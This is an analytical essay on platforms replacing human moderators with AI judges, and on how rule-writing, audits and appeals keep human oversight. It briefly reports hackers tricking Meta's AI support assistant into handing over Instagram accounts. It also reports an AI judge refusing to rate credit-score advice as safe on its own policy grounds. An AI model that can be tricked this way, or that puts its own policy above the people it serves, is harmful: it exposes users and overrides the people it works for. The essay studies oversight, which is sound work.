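TikTok has given clearer numbers for some of its job cuts, but how those cuts affected users is harder to judge. In the summer of 2025 it dismissed moderation teams of about 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). That August it announced cuts in London, covering 439 moderation jobs according to Net Influencer's *TikTok Faces UK Parliamentary Scrutiny Over Content Moderator Job Cuts*.

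In July 2026, TikTok said it planned to cut 667 jobs in Ireland, 40% of its staff there, mainly in trust and safety. It also planned to create 320 jobs, and *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) put the net loss at about 300. *Fresh fears for Dublin jobs as TikTok plans lay-offs* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports another round of planned layoffs in September. TikTok also cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore in July, but didn't say how many when asked (*TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*, The Straits Times, 2026).

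TikTok said it made the London cuts to concentrate the work in fewer places and use AI to expand its moderation, The Independent reported. The company also says it took down over 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and that automated tools made more than 97% of those removals, which means people made fewer than 6 million.

The 97% figure may understate the importance of human moderators because it leaves out the videos they reviewed and kept up, as well as harmful videos that nobody found. Automated tools may also handle mostly easy cases. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), former TikTok moderator Lynda Ouazar says that human moderators protect the public from what the algorithms let through.

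The Irish cuts may also affect the people who supervise the AI. The union Data-CWU says the jobs at risk include specialists who write TikTok's rules, experts in local languages, and staff who handle child abuse material and violent extremism. People still have to write an AI judge's rules and notice when they no longer fit. If the union is right, TikTok is removing some of the human control that companies usually promise to keep.

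Former London moderators say the cuts there were really meant to stop them from unionizing. Foxglove's *TikTok faces first legal action over unlawful union-busting in London* (2025), a press release from a group supporting the workers, says that two months before TikTok announced the cuts, it had promised to hire hundreds more moderators. The redundancy process began a week before a planned union vote, according to TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege 'Union Busting'* (2026). The moderators took their case to an employment tribunal, and four others filed a second claim, which Cloete (2026) reported in *TikTok facing second union busting lawsuit in the UK*. TikTok told The Independent that the claims were "baseless".

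British MPs also objected. Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked TikTok in an October 2025 letter how it would protect users. In November, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, said the company had failed to show that using more AI would not increase the risks, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025). Her criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence that users came to harm.

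In July 2026, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect children, which could lead to a large fine. Israel reports this alongside the layoffs, but the accusation doesn't show that the layoffs caused the alleged failure.

### Is the problem AI or the staff cuts?

The most relevant complaints come from people who couldn't find anyone to fix a mistake. In March 2026, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't request another review. Athenia Rodney lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until *The New York Times* intervened.

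Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have human reviewers handle appeals. Meta points out that its older tools banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about, so these cases can't show that the new models are less accurate. They still illustrate how hard it can be to correct a mistake when no person responds.

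Meta's policy is that people make the final decision when someone appeals an account ban, but many users doubt that this happens. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, received more than 750 public comments on its first case about an account ban. Many commenters thought Meta had decided their cases automatically, even on appeal, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. They could be mistaken, because users can't see who made a decision. The Board wants platforms to disclose the role of automation and to prioritize human review in edge cases.

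Meta imposed the ban in that case in 2025, before the new systems spread, and the Board agreed with it. But in *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*, the Board criticized Meta for being slow to review two clear threats against a journalist. She got the company's attention by complaining to employees she knew. Meta's reporting system evidently worked badly even when it had more staff, and personal contacts helped make up for that. An employee told *The Guardian* that even people who know someone at Meta now struggle to reach anyone who can help.

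Much of this could have happened without any new AI. When a company disbands a team, nobody on it is left to answer messages, whatever replaces it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022, the company cut much of its trust and safety staff. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that the use of derogatory terms rose by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people, according to APC. X also restored banned accounts and changed its approach to moderation, which could also have contributed to the rise. This was years before Meta's change, so moderation can get worse without AI judges.

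Automation is more clearly the cause of errors that spread quickly. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's wrongful removals for what the company called a very brief period. In 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000 and Constantin at 34,000. The assistant does customer support, not moderation, but a trick that works on one copy of an AI system will probably work on every copy. However, a company can also correct a faulty system everywhere at once, which is much harder with thousands of people.

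Replacing reviewers may also cut off a source of training data. Meta's models learned partly from human decisions on appeals, so they will have fewer new human decisions to learn from as AI takes over more of this work. Later models would have to rely more on old human decisions, which won't cover new slang or scams, or on decisions by other AI systems. This finding is the closest to AI feedback because it concerns the labels that train a model. The loss of training data would be a problem even if Meta had kept every employee and given them other work.

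Wrongful removals in languages other than English could happen because the AI understands those languages poorly, or because Meta lost the people who would have corrected it. To separate these causes, a company could introduce AI review in some languages before others while keeping the same number of staff in both groups, then have people recheck a random sample from each. Meta describes its rollout as phased, so it may already have some of the data for this comparison.

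## Which human controls remain: rules, audits and appeals

A company that stops paying harm-labelers can still have people write its AI judge's rules, check a sample of its labels, and hear complaints about the results. If these jobs give people as much control as labeling did, AI feedback has moved the human check without removing it. To count as a check, they must pass the same four tests: independent errors, competence, power over the outcome, and results that outsiders can see.

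### Who writes the rules

Rule-writers have far more power than labelers because one sentence in a constitution can affect every label an AI judge makes, while a labeler's choice barely changes a preference model.

Very few people have the power to write the rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name as authors, together with several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic says it also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. Claude then uses the finished text to rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train future models on those rankings. Claude has therefore helped write the rules and also interprets and applies them, so a blind spot could affect all three steps unless a person catches it.

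Anyone can read the constitution, and Anthropic has a good reason for publishing it, since people can then tell intended behavior from unintended behavior. But the company decides when to publish. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic used it in training, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic didn't publish the official text until the following January, when people were already using the model.

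The constitution doesn't cover everything. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialized models don't fully fit it. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Harm labels often depend on details at that level, such as how much a model may explain about a software flaw.

Like Bai and colleagues, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favors written principles over crowdworkers' opaque choices because the public can debate the principles. But the public can't necessarily change them.

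Anthropic has experimented with giving the public some of that power. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), members of the public proposed guidelines for a model's behavior and voted on them. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* says that model performed as well as, or even better than, the model it was compared with.

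The voters had only limited control. The researchers made several subjective decisions when they turned free-text statements into principles. They didn't show participants examples of model behavior, which might have helped them see how abstract principles would work in practice. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. If voters approve one principle that protects free expression and another that forbids demeaning religious groups, and a user asks for a rude joke about a religion, the AI judge has to decide which principle matters more without guidance from the vote.

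*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out another problem with majority voting, which is that the winning principles govern the model even when it serves people who voted against them. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement, much as a soft label does when human labelers disagree. In a computer simulation, the proposed process held up when half the citizens were bad actors, as long as 75% of the deliberative body's members were well-intentioned. That is a big assumption, since anyone trying to capture the process would probably start with that body.

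### What a principle cannot anticipate

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation". They prefer to train good judgment for most decisions, but keep a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on giving serious help with a bioweapons attack.

An AI judge that only follows rules will miss any harm that the rule writers overlooked, so its errors are correlated with theirs by design. A judge that uses good judgment may recognize the new harm, but this reduces human control, because a model has made a decision that a person could not have predicted from reading the rules. Askell and colleagues accept that relying on judgment makes behavior less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate.

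A sensible rule can also teach a model the wrong lesson. For example, a rule might tell a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. A model that follows it even when the advice doesn't help might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Because this fault wouldn't be visible in the rule itself, someone would have to examine the trained model's behavior, as the Constitutional AI researchers did when they noticed their model's stock reassurances.

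*C3AI* notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any specific principle in it. It cites earlier research which found that a few general principles were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. Rule-writers can therefore be competent, powerful and open about their work and still not know what effect their rules have, so they need somebody to check the labels.

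### Auditing a million labels

Suppose an AI judge labels 1,000,000 answers, 1,000 of which are harmful. It flags 900 of the harmful answers and mistakenly flags 100 harmless ones. It passes the other 999,000, including the remaining 100 harmful answers.

The judge's 99.98% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that passed everything would be right 99.9% of the time. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, discuss this problem because the EU requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining accuracy, so a platform could choose whichever measure makes it look best. They recommend reporting precision together with recall, which is the share of harmful items that the system flags. The judge in this example has 90% precision and 90% recall.

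Precision is fairly cheap to measure, because people need only check some of the 1,000 flagged answers. To measure recall, they have to look for 100 misses among 999,000 answers. If they check n answers at random, the chance of finding at least one miss is about

1 − (1 − 100/999,000)ⁿ.

This reaches 95% when n is about 30,000. At 30 seconds an answer, one person would need 250 hours to read that many, or about six weeks of full-time work. Reading all one million answers would take about four years.

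Finding one miss shows that misses exist, but not how common they are. A sample of 30,000 would contain three misses on average. If the auditors found exactly three, the 95% confidence interval for the total would run from about 20 to 290, so the judge's miss rate could be from 2% to 24%.

Auditors make mistakes too. If they overlook one harmful answer in five, they need to check about 37,500 answers for the same 95% chance. False alarms are a bigger nuisance. Auditors who wrongly call 1% of harmless answers harmful would report about 300 false misses along with the three real ones, so someone would have to recheck every reported miss.

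This kind of audit would bore auditors much more often than it would distress them, since about three of the 30,000 answers are harmful. Checking the flagged answers is more distressing, because nine in ten of them are harmful.

### Searching where the judge is unsure

Auditors can save a lot of time if the AI judge gives a probability with each label. Suppose that 80 of the 100 misses are among the 20,000 passed answers whose labels had the lowest probabilities. One answer in 250 in that group is a miss, so auditors have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they check about 750 of them, which takes six hours instead of six weeks.

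*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) develops a general version of this idea. The AI judge rates every item and people rate a subsample, with more human ratings for the types of item where the AI's ratings are less predictable. Kim criticizes the usual practice of reporting an agreement figure and then replacing the human raters, and finds very little guidance on how much human review to keep.

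But this search can't find the other 20 misses, which are among the 979,000 answers that the judge passed with high confidence. A judge that doesn't recognize a coded slur won't report low confidence because of it. The commercial judge Jev had confident misses like these. Another model's low confidence might point to some of them, but only if that model doesn't have the same blind spot.

Random sampling can find confident misses, but it's slow. Auditors would have to check roughly 140,000 of the 979,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20. A company could spread this out by checking 10,000 a week for 14 weeks, as long as neither the judge nor the material changed much during that time.

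The best plan is probably to sample both groups at different rates and scale up the results. Wei and colleagues recommend this approach, known as stratified sampling, and tested it in simulations and on Reddit data. In the example, suppose auditors check 2,000 of the 20,000 unsure answers and find 8 misses. That is a tenth of the group, so they estimate 80 misses there. They also check 10,000 of the confidently passed answers and find no misses, a result they would get about four times in five. Their best estimate is then 80 misses in total, 20 fewer than the true number.

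Finding no misses in 10,000 answers also doesn't rule them out. At the usual 95% confidence level, the confident group could still contain nearly 300. A company that published only the estimate of 80 would leave out most of the uncertainty, which comes from the confident group. The consistent errors that do the most damage in training are especially likely to be in that group.

### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

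Pinterest already uses a similar kind of sampling every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. Pinterest uses the labels to measure harm for platform moderation, but a chatbot company could use much the same method to audit harm labels.

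1. Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score. Posts with higher scores and more views have a greater chance of entering the day's sample, which has between 10,000 and 100,000 posts in the examples given.
2. A language model labels the sampled posts, using a policy description that Pinterest's experts have reviewed.
3. The estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. If one post was ten times as likely to be chosen as another with the same number of views, it counts a tenth as much.
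4. People check a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest also retests the language model from time to time on posts that experts have labeled.

In three policy areas, violating posts were 6 to 11.4 times as common in samples chosen using risk scores as in samples the company chose by views alone. The scores aren't used to decide what counts as a violation. Posts with low scores can still be sampled, so the method may still find violations that the scoring model confidently missed.

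The language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' on the expert-labeled posts, and its labels cost about 95% less. Pinterest can now measure prevalence daily instead of monthly or quarterly. The system can detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5%, and it alerts an employee when a change is large enough.

Rare harms are still hard to measure this way, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real violations. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction. Let c be the share of violations that the AI judge catches and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Then

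true share = (measured share − f) / (c − f).

Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and a judge flags 90% of violating posts (c) and 1% of harmless ones (f). The measured share is 1.089%, about eleven times the true share. With the correct values of c and f, the formula gives the true 0.1%. But if people estimate f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected share is 0.21%, more than double the truth. If they estimate it at 1.1%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible. To measure f to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless items.

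Pinterest leaves this correction out of its main figure and monitors the error rates separately. This is reasonable for spotting trends, because a constant error shouldn't make prevalence appear to rise or fall, but it makes the level itself less reliable. Dobi and colleagues also report that day-to-day changes often come more from label quality or a shift in topics than from sampling error, and a larger sample doesn't help with those changes.

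Pinterest's audit does well on two of the tests, because experts set the standard and an alert can lead to action. The language model is also separate from the models that enforce the rules, so the audit is less likely to miss the same harms that enforcement misses. Outsiders can see much less than the company can, because Pinterest keeps the actual prevalence of sensitive violations confidential and the paper doesn't give the number of posts that people check.

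### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

An audit loses much of its value if the auditors just accept the AI judge's labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much people change their labels when they see a model's suggestions. They hired 410 online workers to label themes in quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. Half the quotes came from New York conversations about health and vaccine decisions, and half from Boston conversations before a mayoral election. The study did not test harm labels, which can be just as subjective.

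| New York quotes, GPT-4 suggestions | People didn't see them | People saw them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score against the human majority (F1; 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

Llama's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people saw its suggestions. Some of the increase may have come from people labeling more accurately, since there were 20 possible labels and a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. Without an independent set of correct answers, the experiment can't separate helpful reminders from automation bias. Either way, a company that wants to know whether people agree with its AI judge has to ask people who haven't seen the judge's answers.

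The suggestions did not save time either. Workers took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although an extra question about whether the suggestions helped may explain part of the increase. Workers also felt more confident with the suggestions.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which the correct answers were known. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong row or column, and only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the rules.

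The experiment can't show whether automation bias explains all of this, because every participant saw a suggestion and there was no comparison group. In one table, the suggested figure was right for a technical reason, but only 21% of participants accepted it. Anyone who blindly trusted the AI would have accepted it. Many participants probably didn't understand the rule, which is a failure of competence. Attitudes also mattered, because participants skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they rejected more correct suggestions.

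Mistakes of this kind could seriously weaken an audit. The sample of 750 unsure answers contains three misses on average, which gives auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one if they recognize every miss. If they recognize only 31%, the chance falls to about 60%, and they would need about 2,400 answers to restore the 95% chance. The 31% comes from emissions tables, so the figure for harm labels could be quite different.

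One simple remedy is for auditors to label each item before they see the AI's answer. The software can also make disagreeing as easy as agreeing. Beck and colleagues found that people rejected fewer suggestions when they also had to type in the right figure. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Companies can also plant wrong suggestions to find out how often reviewers accept them. Near misses are a better test than absurd errors, which are easy to catch. The experiment in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), on reporting illegal content, included near misses in which the AI cited a similar but incorrect section of the law.

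### Appeals and legal duties

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 17, 2024, gives people a right to challenge a platform's moderation decisions. They can complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The act doesn't require a person to make the original decision, but under Article 20(6), quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone.

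Appeals do well on two of the tests. A platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and must give the user its reasons and information about out-of-court settlement. The independence of the review is less certain. The word "supervision" seems to allow an AI system to recommend an outcome that a staff member then approves, the arrangement most exposed to automation bias. Many Meta users already doubt that a person considers their appeals.

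Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission online copy, as of July 2026) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

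None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarizes the amending law that changed the timetable in July 2026. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and border control, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products such as lifts and toys, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Neither content moderation nor making harm labels is on the high-risk list, although the Commission can propose additions.

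A duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little even where it applies. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and neglects the design and setting of the work, which also cause the bias. The experiments give some support to that criticism. In Beck and colleagues' study, participants who first saw three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who first saw three correct ones. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, people still adopted most of the suggestions when these were labelled as coming from AI.

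Harm labels have no equivalent of an appeal, because a chatbot user can't trace a bad answer to the labels behind it. The closest substitute is the decision to release a model. The person who approves a release has far more power than a labeler had, because they can stop the whole model. But they can't read a million answers, so they have to rely on test results. If the AI judge that labeled the training data also graded the tests, the results will also leave out the harms it confidently missed. Before approving a release, that person should also see the results of an audit in which auditors labeled a random sample of answers without the judge's help.

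## Which kinds of harm still need human review

Auditors can correct an AI judge only on harms they understand, and some of the material they check can hurt them. A company therefore has to decide which kinds of harm are worth a person's attention. Five things strengthen the case for a person:

- AI judges are unreliable on that kind of material.
- A miss would do severe damage, or damage that nobody can undo.
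- The law gives a person's review special weight.
- The meaning depends on local context.
- The harm is new, so nobody has written rules or collected labels for it.

The main consideration on the other side is the injury that review can do to the reviewer. A rough way to compare the two is to ask how many items a person must look at to correct one mistake:

items per correction = 1 / (share the AI judge gets wrong × share of those mistakes the person corrects).

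If an AI judge mislabels 2% of violent videos and a moderator would correct 80% of those mistakes, the moderator has to watch about 63 videos for each correction. If a judge mislabels 25% of answers about pensions, a financial adviser who corrects the same share of mistakes has to read only five answers for each correction, and they are unlikely to be distressing. Watching 63 videos can still be worthwhile if a mistake would cause severe enough harm. But the most gruesome items are often the easiest to recognize, so human review of them may do little good.

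### Six judges and two kinds of harm

In May 2026, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, compared six AI judges across kinds of harm. Each judge assessed the same chatbot answers to about 350 prompts, in six languages.

Three hundred of the prompts asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or deciding on a visa extension. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English, and Google Translate turned the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Each judge then answered six yes-or-no questions about every answer.

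The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two judges. The table shows the lowest and highest alpha among the six languages.

| Question to the judges | Advice and automated decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 0.05 to 0.60 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Is the answer safe? | −0.04 to −0.01 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
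| Is it helpful? | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Does it explain itself? | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.10 to 0.25 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

(The paper prints identical figures for French and Farsi in the advice group, probably a copying error.)

The judges agreed fairly well about which answers on violence were safe. Their agreement on advice was no better than chance, although their raw agreement in English was 74%.

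Claude Haiku 4.5, the one judge that called most of the advice unsafe, may be responsible for most of that. Six judges form 15 pairs, and Haiku is in five of them. If the other judges agreed with each other on 98% of answers, and Haiku agreed with each of them on 25%, the average would be

(10 × 98% + 5 × 25%) / 15 ≈ 74%,

which matches the figure in the paper. It would also put alpha slightly below zero. Haiku's stated reason was that a language model shouldn't give this kind of advice at all. That is a disagreement about policy, and collecting more labels won't settle it. Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot may estimate a credit score.

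Vishnubhotla and colleagues call cultural sensitivity the least reliable criterion overall, though the judges agreed even less about safety when rating advice. The question about cultural sensitivity was vague, so people might not have agreed on it either. Gemini, for example, sometimes judged whether an answer mentioned the user's culture and sometimes whether it stereotyped anyone.

GPT-4o mini refused most of the violent requests, so the judges mainly had to recognize a refusal or a stock disclaimer. The result for violence is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the judges were rarely tested on spotting usable instructions for an attack in a long, cooperative answer.

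The study also measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy, because no people labeled the answers. Six judges that all passed the same dangerous answer would look perfectly reliable. GPT-4o mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, but it was judging advice it had written itself.

The researchers read some of Gemini's verdicts and noticed that it was better at detecting what an answer contained than what it left out. The chatbot often gave a bare answer, such as a credit score range, without warning that it was a guess, and Gemini did not flag the omission. In one case, Gemini labelled the Hindi translation of an answer unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which also lacked them. Rewording an English answer without changing its substance also changed some verdicts. Gemini's safety labels for different versions of the same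 answer matched 78% of the time.

All six judges came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. But the weakness on omissions matters for several of the harms below, because the danger in a medical or counseling answer is often what the chatbot left out.

### Graphic violence

AI can probably do most of the routine labeling of graphic violence on its own. A model can usually recognize a beheading without help, and the people who would otherwise watch it are among those most likely to be hurt by the job. But this conclusion needs stronger evidence, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested only text. A platform that relies on AI to label video should run its own test and publish the results.

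Human review is still useful when the same footage can be either propaganda or evidence of a war crime. Telling which it is depends on who posted the video, what the caption says and what is happening in the region, so it needs a moderator who knows the conflict. The moderator can often decide from the caption, a transcript and one or two still frames. The experiments on blurring give little reason to think that altering the images would protect moderators, so showing fewer of them is safer.

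A trained person should promptly review credible threats against a named target, because a missed threat can get someone killed and the reviewer doesn't have to look at anything gruesome. Crowdworkers with clear instructions can probably label the audit sample for written violence in a chatbot's training data, where nobody is in immediate danger.

### Child sexual abuse material

Much of the work on child sexual abuse material involves copies of files that someone has already identified. Companies find them by matching hashes. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's data, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), a US appeals court ruling, describes how Google does it:

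1. An employee views a suspicious file and confirms that it shows abuse.
2. Google stores the file's hash, with a standard code for the type of content.
3. When a file with the same hash turns up in another account, Google reports it without anyone looking again.
4. If a suspicious file matches nothing on the list, an employee reviews it.

US companies must report such material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, companies sent it 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos that year, of which 13.9 million images and 7.3 million videos were unique. The other 34.5 million files, or 62%, were repeats. Images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times.

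NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share with companies. By the end of 2025, the list had 12.1 million hashes and 78 companies were using it. This is probably the best use of human labels in the field, because careful review by a few trained people can spare thousands of others from seeing the file.

#### New images

The hashes in *Brillhart* change if anyone alters the file at all, and no list of known images can include one that was just made. In September 2026, the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reported more than 300 such ads on Facebook and Instagram that year. Most used AI to alter a photo of a child.

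Two months later, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Is Refusing to Remove AI-Generated Videos of Coaches*, described AI-made videos of coaches touching young athletes inappropriately. Meta first decided that the videos didn't break its rules, then reversed its decision when the reporter followed up. The case shows that Meta didn't recognize a new form of abuse until an outsider asked about it. It doesn't show that human reviewers would have done better, because we don't know whether a person or an AI system made the first decision.

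An AI system can flag new images like these, but a person should confirm them, because a missed image may leave a child with an abuser and a false alarm may lead police to an innocent parent.

Few people can legally do this job. US law makes it a crime to possess the material or to access it with intent to view it, and Brillhart was charged with both. A company therefore can't send these images to crowdworkers, and an outside researcher can't ask for a random sample to audit. Authorized analysts at NCMEC, trained employees and the police do the work, which is some of the most distressing in moderation. Confirming each new file once and matching the copies keeps the number of viewings as low as possible.

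#### Why it matters to police who looked

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company has already examined a file, police can usually look at it without a warrant, provided they learn nothing significant that the company hadn't found. US courts disagree about whether a hash match counts as examining a file.

In *United States v. Lowers*, Google's software flagged 156 files in a Google Drive account. A Google employee and an NCMEC employee each viewed the same 31 files. Police in Virginia then opened at least three of the others without a warrant, according to the legal blog post *Defendant Had Reasonable Expectation of Privacy in Google Drive Files* (2026). The Fourth Circuit compared the files to papers in a filing cabinet and held that the police needed a warrant. The court still allowed the evidence because it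 considered the connection to the illegal search too remote.

The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in July 2026. Google had found four files in Brillhart's accounts. Its employees had viewed three of them, and software had matched the fourth by its hash. The court reasoned that the software only saved a person from confirming what someone at Google had already seen in an identical file. It cited estimates that two different files share a hash less than once in a billion times. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth treat an unopened file more like a sealed envelope.

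The Eleventh Circuit left open whether a search with no human involvement would count. That question arises when an AI system flags a new image, because nobody has ever looked at the file. The system's error rate is also likely to be far higher than one in a billion. The legal argument for human review is therefore strongest for new material.

The law may change soon. In January 2026 Wisconsin's highest court allowed a search although nobody at Snapchat or NCMEC had viewed the flagged video, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *State v. Gasper*. The defendant appealed, and the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider on September 28 whether to take the case. A separate petition in October, *Blocker v. United States* (2026), asks whether accepting a company's terms of service allows police to search a user's files without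 a warrant.

This doesn't mean companies should make employees view every matched file. Where a court requires a warrant, police can ask a judge for one, and a hash match would probably be good grounds. Getting a warrant takes time, but it spares an employee from seeing the file and adds an independent check.

#### Reports that police can't use

Besides recognizing the image, a company needs to give NCMEC enough information to tell where the offense took place. More than 10% of company reports in 2025 didn't contain enough.

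Amazon sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in data for training AI models, but they contained nothing that could help police find an offender or a victim. Amazon said its safeguards for training data couldn't provide as much detail as tools for consumer services, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). The reports also misled the public. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blames an ambiguous checkbox on NCMEC's form, which made old images in training data look the same as new AI-made ones. Excluding Amazon's submissions, about 182,000 reports in 2025 concerned offenders who had possessed, made or tried to make AI-made material.

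Police had complained about Meta's reports too. At a trial in New Mexico, NCMEC's Fallon McNulty testified that about two-thirds of the country's specialist police units had at one point declined to accept them. According to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, this was partly because Meta kept reporting the same viral memes and, when hackers had taken over an account, named only the original owner. McNulty said Meta's reports had improved over the last two years or so. NCMEC also saw improvement from Amazon in early 2026.

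The figures don't separate reports that a person checked from reports that nobody did, so we can't tell from them whether AI caused these failures. Amazon's software may have identified most of the images correctly. The reports lacked details an investigator needs, such as who uploaded a file and whether someone else controlled the account. Having more people confirm that the images showed abuse wouldn't have helped. A company needs people trained in investigation to design its reports and to check the urgent ones.

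### Suicide and mental health conversations

AI judges seem to do best with users who say plainly that they are in danger. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared four AI judges with clinicians on conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The judges agreed with the clinicians more closely when the user's risk was imminent and openly disclosed. The paper urges caution about this result because the subgroups were small, but it is plausible, since a stated plan is easier to recognize than an indirect sign, such as a user mentioning giving away a pet and then changing the subject.

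Harm can also build up gradually over a conversation, which is why Lee and colleagues simulated counseling conversations of up to ten exchanges. They argue that the same reply can mean different things depending on whether the user or the chatbot first raised a harmful idea. Neither a person nor a model can judge that from a single answer, so the developer has to show the labeler the whole conversation.

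It makes sense for AI to watch for open statements of intent at any hour and respond with crisis information. Clinicians should write the rules for that response, label ambiguous conversations, and read a random sample of the conversations that the AI judge rated low-risk. Crowdworkers are a poor substitute for clinicians, since even the experts in Lee and colleagues' study missed some subtle harm at first.

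Some users may talk to a chatbot precisely because no person is listening, and they may say less if they know that people could read these conversations. Testing and training on simulated conversations avoids this problem, but simulated users may be more forthcoming than real ones.

### Hate speech in dialects and less-resourced languages

A less-resourced language has little text for training AI models, but it may have many speakers. The 12 South Asian languages in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's benchmark together have more than 1.2 billion. When the researchers gave a chatbot the same prompt in all 12, its answers received the same safety label in every language only 12.8% of the time. When one prompt asked whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, the answers were labelled "unsafe" in English and Hindi but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi.

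The 12.8% sounds worse than it is. All 12 labels had to match, and a chatbot whose answers got their usual label 84% of the time, independently in each language, would manage that for only

0.84¹² ≈ 12% of prompts.

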